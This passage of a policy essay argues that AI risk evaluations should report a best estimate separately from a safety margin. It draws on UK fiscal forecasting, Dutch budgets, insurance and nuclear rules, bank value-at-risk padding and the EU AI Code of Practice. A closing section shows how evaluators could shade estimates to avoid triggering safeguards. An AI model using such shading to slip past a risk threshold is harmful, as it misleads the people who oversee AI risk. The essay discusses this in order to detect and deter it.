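A fixed margin doesn't correspond to a single probability. Adding 6.4 points to the best estimate means acting when the chance that the true score is over the threshold exceeds 10% if the standard deviation is 5, but 26% if it is 10.

### Britain's forecast and the chancellor's margin

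Britain has kept its budget forecast separate from the margin since 2010. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body, makes the forecast. The chancellor, who runs the finance ministry, sets taxes and spending, and so decides the margin between the forecast and the government's own limit.

In October 2026 that limit required revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) gives a central forecast, which the forecasters call their best estimate, of a £15 billion surplus. It puts the chance of meeting the target at 56%, and shows how much larger the surplus would have to be for a better chance. The last column below adds the loss ratio that would justify each margin, where the loss ratio is the cost of missing the target by £1 billion divided by the cost of beating it by £1 billion:

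| Forecast surplus | Chance of meeting the target | Implied loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £15 billion (actual) | 56% | 1.3 |
| £25 billion | 60% | 1.5 |
| £50 billion | 70% | 2.3 |

The chancellor, John Healey, was presenting his first budget, according to the Institute for Government's *Budget 2026* (2026). He chose a margin that makes sense if missing the target is only slightly worse than beating it. He may not believe that, since a bigger margin would have meant higher taxes or lower spending straight away. But his critics can argue about the margin without disputing the forecast. Chancellors since 2010 have kept an average margin of close to £30 billion, and Hall-Strutt (2026), in the OBR's own summary, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, calls the current one small relative to the risks. Canadian members of parliament couldn't debate the margin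 separately from the forecast, because the caution in their budgets was hidden.

The order of work also protects the forecast. The OBR finished a forecast that excluded new policies and sent it to the chancellor on September 18. It then received the government's proposed measures and changed the forecast only to include their effects. In earlier years the Treasury had seen interim versions, but this time it asked to see only the final one. The OBR also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers.

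The OBR states its uncertainty, so readers can check that too. Its three probabilities fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of nearly £100 billion. Forecasts with that spread would typically miss by about £65 billion, but the median miss three years ahead has been £34 billion since 2010. The OBR may have good reasons for the wider spread, since the economy is much larger in cash terms than it was in 2010 and the next shock could be worse than most. If £34 billion is the better guide to future misses, the chance of meeting the target is about 62%.

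The estimate and the margin can each still be wrong when they are reported separately. The OBR overestimated productivity growth for years before lowering its forecast in November 2025, and governments since 2022 have repeatedly delayed their plans to reduce borrowing. But forecasters can learn from a best estimate that turns out wrong, and the OBR publicly reviews its old forecasts, most recently those for 2024–25 in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026).

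### Dutch budgets after the caution came out

Dutch governments set spending limits for their whole term in office and rely on an independent forecaster, the Central Planning Bureau (Bos 2008, *The Dutch Fiscal Framework*). From 1994 they openly based these plans on deliberately low growth forecasts. In the late 1990s the economy grew much faster than assumed, which brought several years of unexpected revenue. By 2010 the growth forecast no longer included any caution. The Studiegroep Begrotingsruimte, a group of officials and experts who advise on budget rules, includes a chapter on "realistic forecasting" in its 18th report, *De toekomst begint nu*.

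Revenue forecasts have since shown little sign of bias. From 2004 to 2023, the finance ministry's September forecast for the following year was too low ten times and too high ten times.

The budget balance, by contrast, was better than the September forecast in nine of the ten years from 2014 to 2023. The exception was 2020, the first year of the pandemic. If errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, nine or more such years out of ten would occur about 1% of the time. In 2014, 2018 and 2019 the balance beat the forecast even though revenue fell slightly short, so the better balances probably came from lower spending than planned. Officials may have padded their spending plans, or ministries may have been unable to spend the money as fast as they hoped.

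Some of these surprises came very late. In autumn 2023, the government still expected a deficit of 1.8% of GDP for that year, but Van Weyenberg (2024), then finance minister, confirmed to parliament that it was 0.3%. Removing the caution from one forecast therefore didn't make the total unbiased.

### Insurers and nuclear regulators

An insurer has to set money aside for claims it hasn't yet paid. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules since 2016, it first calculates a best estimate, which is the probability-weighted average of future payments in today's money. It then adds a risk margin based on the cost of the capital that another insurer would need to take over the claims.

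Suppose the best estimate is €100 million and the capital needed is €20 million for each of three years. At the original rate of 6% a year, and ignoring interest, the margin is 0.06 × 20 × 3 = €3.6 million. Britain, which inherited these rules, decided that the margin was too large and cut the rate to 4% at the end of 2023. The margin would fall to €2.4 million, but the best estimate would not change, so politicians could argue about how much caution they wanted without changing anyone's estimate of future claims.

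IFRS 17, an international accounting standard, requires insurers to disclose the confidence level that their adjustment for risk corresponds to, a practice AI developers could copy. A reader can then see, for example, that one company holds enough to cover claims in 75% of outcomes and another enough for 90%. Insurers also eventually learn what their claims cost, so outsiders can find out whether the best estimates were padded.

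The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission originally required power companies to build caution into their calculations of how hot reactor fuel would get in an accident by using pessimistic assumptions. For example, they had to assume that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. Since 1988 the commission has also accepted realistic calculations, provided the company works out the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits, such as 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

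Engineers often do this by running a computer simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. Any one run has a 95% chance of being below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 are below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the hottest of the 59 results is at least as high as the 95th percentile. The design passes if that result is under the limit.

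The approach depends on a simulation that engineers have tested against experiments, because running a wrong simulation 59 times does not correct its errors. AI evaluators have no comparably tested simulation of a biological attack. They can still keep the estimate separate from the margin by using realistic assumptions in the calculation and putting the caution in the probability that the regulator requires.

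### Padded percentiles at banks

A figure labeled as a percentile may not be one. Banks report a "value-at-risk" (VaR) for their trading, usually the loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. They calculate it with their own models, and regulators use it to set how much capital the banks must hold.

Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, checked the Value-at-Risk (VaR) figures published by Canada's six largest banks. Over 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded VaR about 74 times, but did so only twice. The researchers estimate that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

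Regulators gave banks a reason to overstate their value-at-risk (VaR). Under the international Basel rules, a bank's capital requirement is its VaR over ten days times a multiplier, which rises from 3 for a bank with up to four breaches in the previous year to 4 for a bank with ten or more. The rules neither reward a bank with no breaches for accuracy nor penalize it for padding its VaR. Wang and Deng's 2006 thesis, *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?*, suggests that banks wanted to avoid punishment by regulators and alarm among investors and clients, but it doesn't test these explanations.

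The multiplier alone can't explain the largest overstatements. Overstating VaR directly raises the capital requirement, so a bank that overstates its risk by more than a third holds more capital than if it had reported accurately and been given the maximum multiplier. Banks may have feared the extra scrutiny more than the extra capital. Part of the excess may also have been unintentional. Perignon and colleagues attribute it both to extreme caution and to banks not allowing enough for gains in one business offsetting losses in another.

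The profit figures may also be partly responsible. According to Wang and Deng, the Bank of Montreal lost money on only 28 of 1,268 days. Steady income, such as customer fees, could have hidden falls in the value of the bank's investments. If so, the VaR figures were less padded than they look. Still, the simple models that Wang and Deng built from past profits and losses did much better. One of them had eight breaches in 1,018 days at the same bank, close to the ten expected.

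Banks can also shade the same figure downward. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada. An accurate VaR would have had 0.63 breaches per quarter:

| Period | Average breaches per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 (financial crisis) | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| All years | 0.54 |

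The banks' figures were too high in calm years and too low in the crisis, when people most needed them. Anyone who checked only the overall average would have missed this and concluded that the banks were well calibrated.

These averages don't show that banks understated risk on purpose, because markets were more volatile in the crisis. Better evidence comes from Begley and colleagues, who found that when a bank's own capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, even after they accounted for differences between banks and market conditions that quarter. A bank short of capital gains most from reporting low risk, because it can then hold less capital. Banks that had just passed the limit of four breaches, and so already faced much of the extra scrutiny, went on to have almost five times as many breaches as banks just under it.

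Banks' percentiles were unreliable even though banks had daily results, a precise definition and a regulator counting the breaches. AI evaluators who publish a 90th percentile will have far fewer outcomes to check it against. If crossing a threshold would halt a developer's product, its evaluators are in a similar position to a bank short of capital.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with the estimate and the margin in separate steps. It is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced AI models. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act.

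Under Measure 3.4, developers estimate "the probability and severity of harm". They may use numbers, such as a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros, but a word such as "moderate" is also enough. Under Measure 4.1, they decide whether the risk is acceptable by applying criteria they have already described, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be "appropriate" for the risk and to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

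| Uncertainty about | Examples in the Code | What belongs in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | The model improves after the assessment | The expected improvement |
| Assessments | Weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments | The average shortfall of past tests |
| Safeguards | Someone gets around them or turns them off | The expected rate of failure |

Under the equal-cost test, everything in the last column is a correction, and only an allowance beyond those corrections is a precautionary margin. The Code calls both a safety margin, so a developer that doesn't list the corrections already in its estimate could count the same one twice.

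Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, developers also give the EU's AI Office "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.3, they supply the risk estimates, the relevant test results, a description of the elicitation, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. With all of this, an official could often tell which parts of a decision came from evidence and which from caution.

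The public may see much less, because under Measure 10.2 developers publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. No developer appears to have published a model report that gives both a numerical estimate under Measure 3.4 and a numerical margin under Measure 4.1. METR's (2025) template for developers' frameworks, which is based on the Code, also calls for "appropriate safety margins", a phrase that allows very different margins.

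Two other measures would help keep estimates unbiased. Under Measure 1.1, developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may give this estimate as a probability distribution, which anyone who sees it can later score. Measure 8.3 lists incentives that encourage "an unbiased assessment" as one sign of a healthy risk culture. An evaluator who overstates a risk out of caution therefore departs from the Code as much as one who understates it.

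### A report for the running example

A developer could put everything a reader needs on one page. For the running example, that page might look like this, with invented figures for the trial and the corrections. "Give or take" means one standard deviation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured uplift | 7 points, give or take 4 from chance variation |
| Correction for weak elicitation | +2 points, give or take 2, based on retests of earlier models |
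| Correction for growth before the next evaluation | +2 points, give or take 2 |
| Correction for trial conditions | −1 point, give or take 1, because participants had more support than most attackers would |
| Best estimate | 10 points, with no precautionary margin |
| Distribution | Roughly normal, standard deviation 5; 10th percentile 3.6, 90th percentile 16.4 |
| Chance of being above the 15-point threshold | 16% |
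| Loss ratio | 9, chosen by the developer's board before the trial |
| Decision | Stronger safeguards apply, because 16% is above 10% |
| Prediction to score later | 80% chance that a second trial of the same size, with better tools, measures between 1 and 17 points |

The best estimate is the measured uplift plus the three corrections, or 7 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 10. If the four sources of error are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √(4² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = 5. A reader who thinks the elicitation correction should be 4 points can change that row and get a best estimate of 12 and a 27% chance of exceeding the threshold.

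The board can see from the row on growth that it needs no further buffer for progress before the next evaluation, unless it wants to guard against unusually fast progress.

The board, not the evaluators, chooses the loss ratio before the trial so that it can't pick one to suit the result. A reader who disagrees with the board's choice of 9 would still reach the same decision at any ratio above about 5.3.

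The predicted range is wide because it includes chance variation in both trials. The expected result is 7 + 2 = 9 points, since better tools should remove the weakness in elicitation. Chance variation in the first trial, uncertainty about elicitation and chance variation in the second trial give a combined standard deviation of √(4² + 2² + 4²) = 6 points. In a normal distribution, 80% of results fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. One retest will rarely prove such a prediction wrong, so evaluators should also make predictions about cheaper tests that they can repeat often.

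### How evaluators could still shade the numbers

Evaluators who know the rule can work out what estimate would produce the decision they want. In the running example, an evaluator who wants to avoid the safeguards only has to lower the best estimate from 10 points to 8.5, which brings the chance of being over the threshold to just under 10%. Reducing the standard deviation from 5 to 3.8 instead has the same effect. Honest evaluators could easily disagree by that much, so neither change would look suspicious in a report that gave only the totals.

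Shading an estimate is harder when evaluators list each part of it and of its uncertainty. Chance variation in the trial alone has a standard deviation of 4 points, so nobody could claim a total of 3.8. To lower the best estimate by 1.5 points, an evaluator would have to cut a specific correction, such as the allowance for weak elicitation, from 2 points to 0.5. Anyone who knew how much earlier models had gained in retests could then object.

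Scoring the predictions is of limited help. If each retest has an error of about 6 points, it would take roughly 60 retests to distinguish an average bias of 1.5 points from chance. Developers won't run 60 large trials of the same kind. They could run that many automated tests, but those wouldn't check the judgement about what the scores mean for a real attack.

A developer can also make shading harder by changing who does the work and in what order. It could assign each correction to a different person, so that no one controls the total, and record the estimate before anyone discusses the safeguards, much as the OBR completes its forecast before it sees the budget measures. A second team could make its own estimate from the same data. Evaluators would still know what their employer wants, because the thresholds are public and everyone in the company knows what a delay would cost.

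Bank regulators could have reduced banks' incentive to pad their estimates by penalizing too few breaches as well as too many. A developer can also judge its evaluators on errors in both directions. But if a finding could stop a release, the evaluators may care more about its effect on the company than about any score for accuracy. In that case, the rows for the corrections and the loss ratio would be the most useful part of the report, because outsiders can question them without waiting for an outcome.
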